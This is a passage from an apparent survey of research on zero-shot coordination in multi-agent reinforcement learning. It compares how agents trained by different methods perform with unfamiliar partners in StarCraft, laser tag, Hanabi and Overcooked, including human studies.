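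The exploration setting for the hierarchies also involved a trade-off between winning more and being harder to exploit. A large forced share for every policy (γ = 0.4) gave the least exploitable play, while a small one (γ = 0.1) gave the highest winnings. Rock-paper-scissors players face the same choice between uniform play and always playing paper, but here adjusting γ can move an agent part of the way between the two extremes.

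### From another seed to another algorithm

An agent's new partners may come from developers who used a different learning algorithm. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested this with five standard algorithms for cooperative games. In IQL, each agent separately learns how valuable its own actions are. VDN and QMIX combine these individual values into a team value. IPPO and MAPPO adjust the agents' policies directly, and MAPPO also uses shared information during training to judge how well the team is doing.

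One of the five tasks was predator-prey, in which three agents chase a fixed prey and earn a point whenever at least two of them touch it at once. The other four are battles from the video game StarCraft II against units that the game controls, with scores scaled to a maximum of about 20. In three of these, marines fight a force with one more marine (5 against 6, 8 against 9 and 10 against 11), and in the fourth, three Stalkers fight five Zealots.

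To score two algorithms together, the researchers merged five pairs of teams with different seeds in every possible split. A team of five, for example, had one agent from the first algorithm and four from the second, then two and three, and so on. Each split played 128 matches. The table shows the scores of teams that trained together and the average score of each algorithm when mixed with the other four algorithms.

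| Algorithm | Predator-prey: together | Predator-prey: mixed | 8 against 9: together | 8 against 9: mixed | 10 against 11: together | 10 against 11: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 14.31 | 4.34 | 19.79 | 16.51 | 19.87 | 18.09 |
| QMIX | 23.30 | 4.35 | 19.81 | 16.83 | 19.88 | 18.28 |
| IQL | 2.00 | 2.41 | 18.85 | 14.63 | 18.90 | 17.11 |
| IPPO | 16.97 | 3.84 | 19.09 | 16.03 | 18.97 | 17.62 |
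| MAPPO | 10.62 | 3.43 | 19.80 | 14.68 | 19.86 | 17.08 |

Mixing usually lowered the score, and it did so drastically in predator-prey. In the 5-against-6 battle, MAPPO's score fell from 18.83 to 9.81 and QMIX's from 17.94 to 11.10.

Unlike the laser tag matrix, these averages do not separate poor coordination from weak partners. QMIX scored only 3.36 in predator-prey when mixed with IQL, but IQL scored 2.00 with its own teammates and may just be bad at the task. Pairs of competent teams are more informative. VDN and IPPO scored 14.31 and 16.97 with their own teammates but 2.37 together, so lack of ability can't explain the low mixed score. Similar algorithms also mixed better in this task. VDN with QMIX scored 8.66 and IPPO with MAPPO 8.78, while VDN or QMIX with IPPO or MAPPO scored between 1.9 and 2.7. The algorithm seems to influence which habits a team settles into, although the pattern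 is weaker in the battle of 5 against 6.

The general drop had exceptions. In the battle against the Zealots, VDN scored 9.88 with its own teammates but 13.74 mixed with QMIX and 13.35 mixed with IQL. IQL in predator-prey also did slightly better with other partners than with its own teammates. In both cases the algorithm had learned the task poorly, so the new partners were often better than the old ones, and the margins of error are wide. With 10 against 11 marines, all five algorithms lost less than 3 points. Wang and colleagues also name IPPO with QMIX in the battle of 8 against 9 as an exception. That pair averaged about 17.6, so it lost less than most pairs but still scored below both original teams.

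The researchers wanted partners with distinct habits, so they dropped four candidate tasks in which teams from different seeds worked together almost as well as teams that had trained together. The tables therefore show how bad the problem can get but give little evidence of how common it is.

The paper's method, POAM, trains agents in mixed teams with partners from all five algorithms. An extra network learns to predict what the teammates see and do, and passes the agent a summary of their behaviour. With teams from new seeds, POAM still scored lower than with its training partners. It did clearly better than the same training without the extra network in three of the five tasks, and slightly better in the other two.

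How many of the agent's own kind are on the team matters too. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Suppose a learner joins two fixed partners who each choose 1 with probability 1/3. If the learner chooses 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability

2 · (1/3)(2/3)(1 − p) + (2/3)² p = 4/9

Since p cancels out, training gives the learner no reason to prefer any particular p. Two copies of the learner playing with one of the old partners win with probability (1 − p)(1/3 + p), which is 4/9 at best and 0 if p = 1. Two agents that trained as a pair can win two thirds of the time, with one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1. In the experiment, where the best possible average was 50 points, copies of a single learner averaged 22.5 and agents that trained in groups averaged 48.9.

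### Choosing opponents and maps together

All the laser tag agents of 2017 trained and played on the same map. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) changed the map as well as the opponent in *MAESTRO*. In their version of the game, each agent sees only a 5 by 5 area in front of it, the first tag ends the match, and the winner gets 1 point while the loser gets −1. The game is therefore zero-sum, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

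MAESTRO chooses training matches by regret, the gap between the best possible score against a given opponent on a given map and the score the agent gets. Opponent and map need to be chosen together because an opponent that attacks head-on may be hardest to handle in the open, and a defensive one in a maze. In an example with three opponents and four maps, the opponent with the highest average regret and the map with the highest average regret together have a regret of 0.4. The pair with the highest regret, 0.6, has a different opponent and a different map.

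The method trains one policy and saves frozen copies of it during training to use as opponents. For each copy, it keeps a list of up to 1,000 maps on which the agent's regret was high. It usually picks the opponent whose list contains the map with the highest regret, but every other opponent has a small chance of being picked. Half the time, the agent trains on a map from the chosen opponent's list. Otherwise it plays on a new random map, which joins the list if the regret is high enough. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score, which is unknown, so the method estimates regret from the highest score the agent has reached on the map.

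The researchers compared MAESTRO with six alternatives, which combined two ways of choosing maps with three ways of choosing opponents: the current policy, all past policies equally, or mainly the past policies that beat the agent most often. The StarCraft II program AlphaStar used the last of these. Each method produced ten agents from different seeds. Every agent from one method played every agent from each other method five times on each of 13 human-designed maps that no agent had trained on, which made 6,500 matches per pair of methods.

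MAESTRO had the highest average score in this round-robin. Averaged over four maps, it also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on only the test map, which MAESTRO had not seen. Broader training therefore helped more than familiarity with the map. In a further comparison, MAESTRO did better when it selected opponents by regret than at random or by how often they won.

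Samvelyan and colleagues also prove that, if training reaches equilibrium and the agents can see the whole map, the resulting policy is an equilibrium policy on every map in the training mix. In their laser tag experiments, the agents see only part of the map and nothing guarantees that training reaches equilibrium, so the evidence for robustness comes from the round-robin. Its ranking depends on which agents entered. All the entrants used the same underlying learning algorithm, and none had trained specifically to beat MAESTRO.

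### Recent work with best responses

Researchers still use and develop PSRO. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) uses it as a comparison method and notes that PSRO has to store more and more policies throughout training. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play PSRO needs, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies.

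*PoolFlip* (2025) applies the idea to a simulated cyber-defence game. Defenders trained against one fixed attacker typically failed against others. Training against each attacker in turn can make the policy swing sharply, because each training step is based only on the current opponent. The researchers therefore adapted PSRO to train defenders against a mixture of attackers.

A best response can also fail against the opponent it was trained on. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), a pursuer chases an evader of unknown type and has a library of policies, each trained from the start of the game as the best response to one type. In one test, the researchers revealed the evader's type partway through and switched the pursuer to the matching policy for the rest of the game. When the switch came late enough, the pursuer did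 worse than with the paper's learned method. The paper attributes this to earlier play, which had led to positions the policy had rarely or never met in training. The moves made before the switch may also account for some of the shortfall, but the result suggests that a policy can perform poorly in unfamiliar positions even when the opponent's habits are familiar.

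## Hanabi: partners who learned different conventions

In laser tag, agents lost points with unfamiliar partners because each had learned where one particular partner tended to go. In the card game Hanabi, agents that have not trained together misinterpret each other's messages, and the losses can be far larger.

### The game and its hints

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, and most of the experiments below use two. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Together the players build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card they add, so a perfect score is 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they see their partners' hands but not their own.

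On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one rank and points to every card in the partner's hand that matches it. The team has eight hint tokens, uses one per hint and regains one by discarding a card or completing a pile. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its pile. Under the strict rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, however many cards it has played.

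Because hints are scarce, players do better when a hint conveys more than its literal content. Suppose a player learns at the start of the game that one of her cards is green. Only 1s are playable at that point, and three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card is playable with probability 0.3 (ignoring the other cards she can see). If she and her partner have agreed to hint only at playable cards, the probability is 1. Such an agreement is called a convention. A convention can also be a purely arbitrary code, such as "green" meaning "play your fifth card", whatever colour that card is.

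### Two perfect codes that fail together

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small signalling game to show how separate training runs end up with incompatible codes. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and can turn a light on or leave it off. Bob then has to guess which animal it is. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

| | Bob takes "on" to mean dog | Bob takes "on" to mean cat |
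|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for a dog | 10 | −10 |
| Alice turns the light on for a cat | −10 | 10 |

Swapping cat and dog throughout leaves the game unchanged, so the rules favour neither code. As in the A-or-B coordination game in the first section, each training run settles on one code by chance, and agents from runs with opposite codes fail when paired. A mismatch scores −10, which is worse than the average of 0 from ignoring the light and guessing at random. When the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and swapped partners, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

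### Other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in Hanabi. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then among the strongest learning methods for the game, averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with other SAD agents. This is a loss of 89% by the measure used for laser tag.

The 12 agents differed in network design as well as seed, with three seeds for each of four designs, so differences in design may account for part of the loss. The researchers also report on an agent from earlier work that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. They had picked this agent for its good cross-play, so its result is probably better than is typical, but it shows that a change of seed alone does not always cause a large drop in score.

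Their remedy, other-play, changes what training maximises. Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected score when the two players use policies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of renaming things that leave the rules and scores unchanged. In Hanabi the researchers used the 120 possible ways of permuting the five colours. In every training game, each player sees the colours under its own random renaming. A card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other, but the renaming is consistent, so a colour hint still points to the right cards. A code like "red means play your fifth card" stops working, because the partner may see that hint as any of the five colours.

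For example, in a game with ten levers, two strangers each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself, but an agent from a separate run chooses the same lever only one time in nine, so the two average about 0.11. An agent trained by other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same score and so relabelling can't exchange it with another. It scores 0.9 with every agent trained the same way.

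In Hanabi, other-play greatly improved cross-play and cost almost nothing in self-play.

| Method | With training partner | With other agents from the same method |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an added prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The added task trains the network to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. On its own, it helped more than other-play did, although it doesn't use symmetries. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play agent than with a self-play agent (15.75 against 9.15).

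Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries in advance. The proof that it is the best choice also assumes that the partner's designer has chosen it. It removes only conventions that depend on breaking a symmetry. The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stays the same however the colours are renamed, and one of the other-play agents learned it. Conventions based on rank also remain, because the piles must go up in order, so the ranks are not interchangeable.

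The researchers also tried training a population of agents and using versions of the cognitive hierarchies that had helped in laser tag, but none of these methods produced high cross-play scores in Hanabi. They point out that all of them would also fail in the lever game. A population that trains together can agree on a lever, but another population may agree on a different one. Training with more partners doesn't help much if they all come to share one convention.

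### Agreement across seeds, failure across methods

*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that played well with agents trained from other random seeds. Rainbow is a general-purpose algorithm that learns how valuable each action is. The version used here receives the current state of the game and the last action but has no memory of earlier moves, so it can't work out a partner's habits during play.

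The researchers trained five Rainbow agents by self-play and had each pair play 1,000 games. The agents did as well with each other, averaging 18.80 points, as with copies of themselves, averaging 18.55. This might suggest that they relied on the literal content of hints and would play well with anyone.

The next test paired the Rainbow agents with seven rule-based programs, most of them written to follow simple, human-like strategies. The agents averaged between 3.69 and 4.67 points across all seven. The table omits two of the programs, one that plays at random and one that is deliberately reckless, because they score close to zero with almost any partner. It shows the average score of the five self-play agents, along with the score of a sixth Rainbow agent that the researchers trained with all seven programs.

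| Rule-based program | With a copy of itself | With Rainbow agents trained by self-play | With the Rainbow agent trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 15.87 | 4.20 | 16.31 |
| Internal | 10.20 | 3.40 | 10.85 |
| Outer | 13.79 | 5.70 | 13.67 |
| VDB | 16.06 | 7.92 | 15.70 |
| Piers | 16.92 | 8.13 | 15.80 |

The same network averaged 14.47 with these five programs after training with them, compared with 5.87 for the self-play agents, so weak partners can't explain the low scores. The self-play agents did best with VDB and Piers, which play a card once it is at least 60% likely to be playable. The other three play a card only when it is certain to be playable. Canaan and colleagues suggest that taking more risk works well with the Rainbow agents, which tend to hint at playable cards.

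A test across seeds pairs agents trained by the same method. If that method always produces the same habits, the partners will match, however arbitrary the habits are. In the lever game, a learner that always settles on the first lever would score perfectly with every other seed, but score zero with a learner that always settles on the last. High cross-play scores between seeds therefore show that a method is consistent, but a separate test is needed to show that its agents can work with agents from other methods.

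The researchers also paired agents with copies of themselves, which were unfamiliar partners. The agent trained on all seven programs scored only 5.62 with its own copy. An agent trained only with IGGI scored 11.01 with IGGI and 0.37 with its own copy. IGGI acts on a hint only when it is certain that the card fits, so a misleading hint does no damage. The researchers suspect that the agent learned to trust every hint it received but never learned to avoid giving bad ones. Two such agents together would quickly run out of lives.

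Training with varied partners helped even when the agent was tested with a familiar one. The agent trained on all seven programs played only about a seventh of its games with IGGI, yet it scored 16.31 with IGGI, while the agent trained only with IGGI scored 11.01. Compared the same way, it also beat the agents trained only with Internal, Outer or Piers, and scored slightly below the one trained only with VDB.

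### Off-belief learning

Other-play blocks some arbitrary codes. Off-belief learning, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, goes further and controls what an agent may infer from its partner's choices in the first place. It starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At each step, the agent interprets all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will follow π₁ from then on. If τⁱ is everything player i has observed and done so far, the value of its position is

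V(τⁱ) = E_{τ ~ B(τⁱ)} [ V^{π₁}(τ) ]

Here τ is a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, and B(τⁱ) gives the probability of each possible history if π₀ had made all the moves. V^{π₁}(τ) is the expected score from τ onward when everyone uses π₁.

A random player chooses hints without regard to which cards are playable, so the player with the green card in the earlier example would keep her estimate at 0.3 and wait for more information. Her partner can still help by also telling her the card's rank, since hints are literally true whoever gives them.

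The full version of the signalling game gives the players safer options. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random and still thinks cat and dog equally likely. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. In all ten runs, Alice learned to remove the barrier, and every pairing scored 5. An ordinary best response to a random partner would end the game instead, because a random Bob might guess wrongly even after seeing the pet.

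A given π₀ provably leads to only one π₁. The beliefs about the past are fixed in advance, so the value of each decision depends only on later decisions, and the whole policy can be worked out backwards from the end of the game. Actions of equal value get equal probability, so separate training runs can't break ties differently. The proof requires players to move in turn. If both chose a lever at the same time, there would be no past action to reinterpret, and separate runs could again settle on different levers.

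A policy that uses only literal information loses some points, so the researchers repeat the process. Level 2 uses the finished level 1 policy as its π₀ and interprets hints as coming from a sensible partner who shares useful facts. Each later level uses the one before it in the same way. The researchers tested the levels with three held-out partners. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that signals mainly through ranks, Color Bot got extra reward early in training for hinting at colours, and Clone Bot learned by behavioural cloning from human games.

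| Method | Copy of itself | Other seeds | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 reaches almost 21 points without conventions, so conventions appear to be worth only about 3 points to a well-trained pair. The other-play agents show the same pattern as in the Rainbow test, scoring 21.77 across seeds but 4.05 with Color Bot. Their 22.81 with Rank Bot fits this pattern because Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents.

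Level 4 does much better than other-play with Color Bot and Clone Bot, but it still scores far lower with Rank Bot and Clone Bot than with other seeds. Part of the gap with Clone Bot may be due to Clone Bot being weak, since teams made up entirely of Clone Bots averaged only 17.46 in three-player games. Level 2 does better than level 4 with Rank Bot, so more levels don't always help.

Even if the policy is unique in theory, the network that approximates it can make bad decisions in some positions. The network learns from games between off-belief agents, so a new partner can lead it into unfamiliar states, where its estimates may be poor. This problem adds to any mismatch in conventions.

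In *Off-Team Learning* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues tried to reduce this shift in inputs by adding 3,200 recorded games by the future partner to the training data. The agent still interprets past actions as in off-belief learning, so it gets used to positions from the partner's games without adopting the partner's conventions. The average score with Rank Bot rose from 14.47 to 15.66, and with Clone Bot from 16.19 to 16.64. Both gains are less than twice their standard error, so chance could explain them.

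The counts of games lost by running out of lives are more informative. The added training reduced the losses caused by the off-belief agent by 25% with Rank Bot and 29% with Clone Bot. But before that training, Rank Bot caused about 77% of the losses in its games and Clone Bot about 89%. Better estimates by the off-belief agent can't stop its partner from misinterpreting hints or taking bad risks. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the training also doesn't remove all of the shift in inputs.

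### Language models in mixed teams

Language models start playing Hanabi without having learned a private code with one partner. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five, and also tested teams that mixed xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini. In these games the models had to keep track of the hints themselves by writing down their deductions each turn, and they got those notes back on the next turn.

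Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams, with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini, scored between the two. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement-learning agents, which score much lower with new partners than in self-play, but they call their evidence preliminary. It covers only one pair of models, and the study's standard design has only ten games for each team size. The paper also describes the mixed teams inconsistently, since its conclusion refers to adding stronger players one after another rather than a single one.

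One possible explanation is that language models learn the same conventions from the same kinds of text, including discussions of Hanabi. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because a mixed team could lose points to mismatched conventions and still score between the two single-model teams. Replacing an o4-mini with a stronger player should raise the score, and this gain could be larger than the loss from the mismatch.

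There is good evidence that the two models differ in basic skill. In a separate check of five-player games, the researchers used a language model to grade how accurately players tracked what everyone knew about their cards. Grok 3 Mini got 0.459 out of 1 and o4-mini 0.252. A player that remembers the hints correctly can help a team whether or not the team shares any conventions. (The grader was o4-mini itself, though it could compare the players' notes with the true state of the game.)

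The language models may also have few conventions to disagree about. Off-belief agents at level 1 score 20.92 in two-player games without using conventions, far more than either model's teams. The gap would probably be wider if all teams were scored the same way, because the language-model teams kept their points when they ran out of lives. This lenient scoring also reduces the penalty for the worst misunderstandings, so the contrast with reinforcement-learning agents is less clear than it looks.

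Players may also agree because they were given the same instructions. Even the study's simplest prompt tells them to look first for safe plays, then for useful hints and then for safe discards. Players who follow the same advice can cooperate without having learned anything in common from their training text.

Some of the study's other observations count against a strong version of the shared-text explanation. Given identical prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing any. Before the researchers trained it on games by o3 and Grok 3 Mini, the small model Qwen3-4B rarely used the simple opening of hinting at 1s and then playing them, so whatever it had already read about Hanabi had not been enough. However, models that differ in risk-taking could still agree on what hints mean, and results from a 4-billion-parameter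 model may not apply to larger ones.

A better test would pair models that score equally well when each plays with copies of itself, so that a lower score in mixed teams would point to mismatched conventions. Researchers could also give different models the same hint in the same position, without strategic advice in the prompt, and compare how they interpret it.

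## Overcooked: self-play agents paired with people

Hanabi partners fail when they misread each other's hints. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game without hints, two cooks in a small kitchen have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. Researchers have tested agents in this game with both people and other programs as partners.

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a grid, and at each time step a cook moves one square, stays put or interacts with the object in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, and the soup is ready after 20 time steps. One of them then puts it in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns both cooks 20 points.

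The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in populations of three. Agents in a population practised with one another, and the method periodically replaced the weakest with a copy of the strongest, slightly changing the copy's training settings.

They also recorded pairs of people playing together, with 12 to 17 usable games for each of five kitchen layouts. They split the games into two halves and trained a network on each half to imitate the players, a method called behavioural cloning. A third kind of agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, so it couldn't succeed just by fitting the quirks of its training partner. On most layouts, this agent started with self-play and gradually shifted to training with the clone, because agents that started with the clone often let it do all the work.

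The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners trained the same way. With the held-out clone, they struggled even to match the first clone's score. The held-out clone's weakness explains only part of this drop, because an agent that Carroll and colleagues trained directly with that clone scored far higher with it than the self-play agents did. The agent trained with the first clone came closer to that higher score.

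### From clones to people

In the human study, 60 participants each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than both alternatives on three layouts and about the same as the better alternative on the other two.

| Layout | What it demands | Result with people for the agent trained with a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tiny shared space | Better than both alternatives and than pairs of people |
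| Coordination Ring | Moving around a loop without blocking each other | Better than both alternatives and than pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Using the strengths of each side of the kitchen | Equally good from one starting side, but from the other it had learned to leave most of the work to its partner |
| Forced Coordination | Working together, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | Weaker, because the clone was a poor model of people |
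| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around | Weaker, for the same reason |

The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues excluded games in which participants made no real attempt to cook, and some of these participants seemed to be testing ways to break the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

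In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population agents had usually learned to play with everyone circling in one particular direction, and when they ran into someone coming the other way, they kept pushing until the person gave way. The agent trained with a clone used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

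People could learn to work around a stubborn partner. In Cramped Room, they noticed that the agent always took the same route to deliver soup and stepped aside. The clone never learns during a game, which may be why self-play agents looked worse in simulation than with people. (The study also used agents from an earlier round of training than the published simulations, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.)

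Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes the learner to a wider range of situations, and the clone's resemblance to a person may not matter. They thought this unlikely because population training, which should have provided some of the same benefit, had also failed. However, their populations had only three agents, which had learned together.

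### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether varied artificial partners could replace the human model. Their method, fictitious co-play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each with a different seed.
2. Keep three copies from each run: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent.
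3. Freeze all 96 copies so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent with a partner drawn at random from these copies in each game.

Partners from separate runs have different conventions, such as which way to walk around a loop. Agents that train together would tend to agree on one convention, like the population in the lever game. The early copies add partners with different levels of skill. None of the partners can adapt, so the new agent has to learn to adapt to them.

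The researchers compared the full method with two versions that trained only with finished agents, one of which also varied the partners' network designs. The table gives average deliveries per game across the five layouts. The human clone was a held-out partner, trained on different games from those used to train the clone elsewhere in the study.

| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
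|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The early copies made a large difference and required no extra training, because the runs already produce them. With four runs, and so 12 partners, the full method averaged 8.4 deliveries with the clone, far more than an agent trained with 32 finished partners. The average rose to 10.6 with 32 runs and only to 10.8 with 128. Varying the network designs helped only when the early copies were left out.

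In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. On average, teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32 agents, or with a human clone (p < 0.001 in each case). These teams did at least as well as the others on every layout. Training without the early copies again lowered the score sharply.

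People moved rarely in the recorded games, which may help explain this result. An agent trained only with skilled partners would have had little practice with someone who stood still. The early copies provide that practice, so they may help as much because they are slow or idle as because their conventions are unfamiliar. Fictitious co-play agents also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

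The result lends support to the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, since partners can be useful in training without imitating anyone. It is weaker evidence that human data has little value, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout and used half of that data for the training clone, considerably less than Carroll and colleagues had. They also trained with a single clone, and suggest combining human models with varied partners.

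Participants preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the one trained with a clone, though the preference was only just significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one, although the two delivered similar numbers of soups, so their preferences did not depend only on the score.

Varying the seeds and skill levels of training partners does not produce partners with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who prefers to make tomato soup in a kitchen that also has onions. A fictitious co-play agent ignored the person's choice and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had learned to maximise the same score, so it had no practice with this kind of preference.

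### Training for variety can produce saboteurs

Separate training runs may settle on similar habits, so some methods search directly for different ones. Comparing the agents' actions is not enough to find them, because two pairs of cooks can take different routes but divide the work the same way, and could then swap partners without losing points. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure difference by how poorly policies score when paired with each other.

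They train policies one after another. With J again standing for the expected score of two policies together, each new policy π maximises

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*)

Here π* is the earlier policy that does best with π, and α sets the size of the penalty π receives for scoring well with π*. The aim is to train a policy that works well with a copy of itself but uses a different convention from all the earlier policies.

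This objective can also reward sabotage. Suppose a cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of the same policy picks it up, and the two then cook normally. Another partner leaves it there, which reveals that it isn't a copy, so the first cook blocks the kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers the score with a copy, but the sabotage brings the score with other partners close to zero, even if both policies otherwise cook in the same way. The pool looks diverse, but its policies behave in ways that no cooperative person would.

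Their remedy, mixed-play, makes it harder to tell when sabotage will pay. At the start of a practice game, each player's actions come at random from either the new policy or the earlier one. At a random moment, both players switch to the new policy, and only the rest of the game counts towards training. The new policy then has to cooperate even after its partner has ignored a handshake. With J_M for the expected score in these games and β for its weight, the full objective is

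J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_M(π, π*)

The researchers tested the mixed-play weight, β, in a small game where two players move along a line and score by landing on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the new policy and the earlier one. With β = 0.5, no player stepped off, and the new policy earned a perfect score when paired with a copy of itself. With β = 1, the new policy followed the same path as the earlier one in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play removed some of the intended variety.

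For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues created eight policies in this way and trained a final agent by combining self-play with imitation of all eight. Twenty-five people played with this agent and three others. In the Coordination Ring layout, the final agent averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for the same method without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that compares actions and 2.08 for self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25.

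Part of the final agent's advantage may be ordinary skill, since it also did much better than the others when paired with a copy of itself. It delivered 5.36 soups on average, compared with 3.06 for the version without mixed-play and 3.47 for the self-play agent. The participants' habits were less varied than the pool. When the researchers matched moments in the games to the eight policies, 20 of the 25 participants most often resembled the first, which came from plain self-play. However, nobody followed one policy throughout, so an agent that knew only the most common convention would still have met unfamiliar behaviour.

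### Requiring a rational partner

Mixed-play works by hiding from an agent whether its partner is a stranger. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that sabotage can be worthwhile even when there is nothing to hide. In one of its examples, two players choose at the same time and both receive the payoff shown.

| | C | D | E |
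|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two sensible pairs of policies are A with C and B with E. Each pair earns 1, and swapping partners earns 0. If the player who chose C switches to D, that pair still earns 0.9, but both players lose 1 if D meets B. The switch lowers the pair's own score by 0.1 and the total score with strangers by 1, so any penalty weight above 0.1 favours the switch, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. Making strangers harder to recognise can't help, because the players observe nothing before choosing.

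Lauffer and colleagues instead require each policy π to be a best response to at least one possible partner policy π′:

π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. The rule excludes D but allows C and E. In the kitchen, it would allow a cook who always walks anticlockwise, since that makes sense with a partner who does the same. It would exclude a cook who blocks the plates for no benefit.

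Their method, rational policy gradient, approximates this rule with extra agents called manipulators. Each policy in the pool trains almost entirely with its own manipulator and is trained only to score well, so it has no incentive to sabotage. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that the policy, by learning to cooperate with it, becomes less compatible with the rest of the pool. It does this by calculating how a change in its actions would alter the policy's next learning step. The policy also plays a few training games with the others in the pool, so that it doesn't do badly with them just because they are unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

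In Cramped Room, policies trained with mixed-play scored 220 with their own copies but 2 with each other. Those trained with only the cross-play penalty scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other. In both cases, agents blocked the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a soup. Policies trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 with both kinds of partner, which suggests that this room has few truly incompatible conventions.

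The result shows that mixed-play can fail, but it does not contradict the good scores with people in Coordination Ring. The layouts differ, and Sarkar and colleagues trained their final agent to imitate how the eight policies played with copies of themselves, not with unfamiliar partners. A sabotaging policy in the pool would probably do more harm in a method like fictitious co-play, where the final agent has to play with it.

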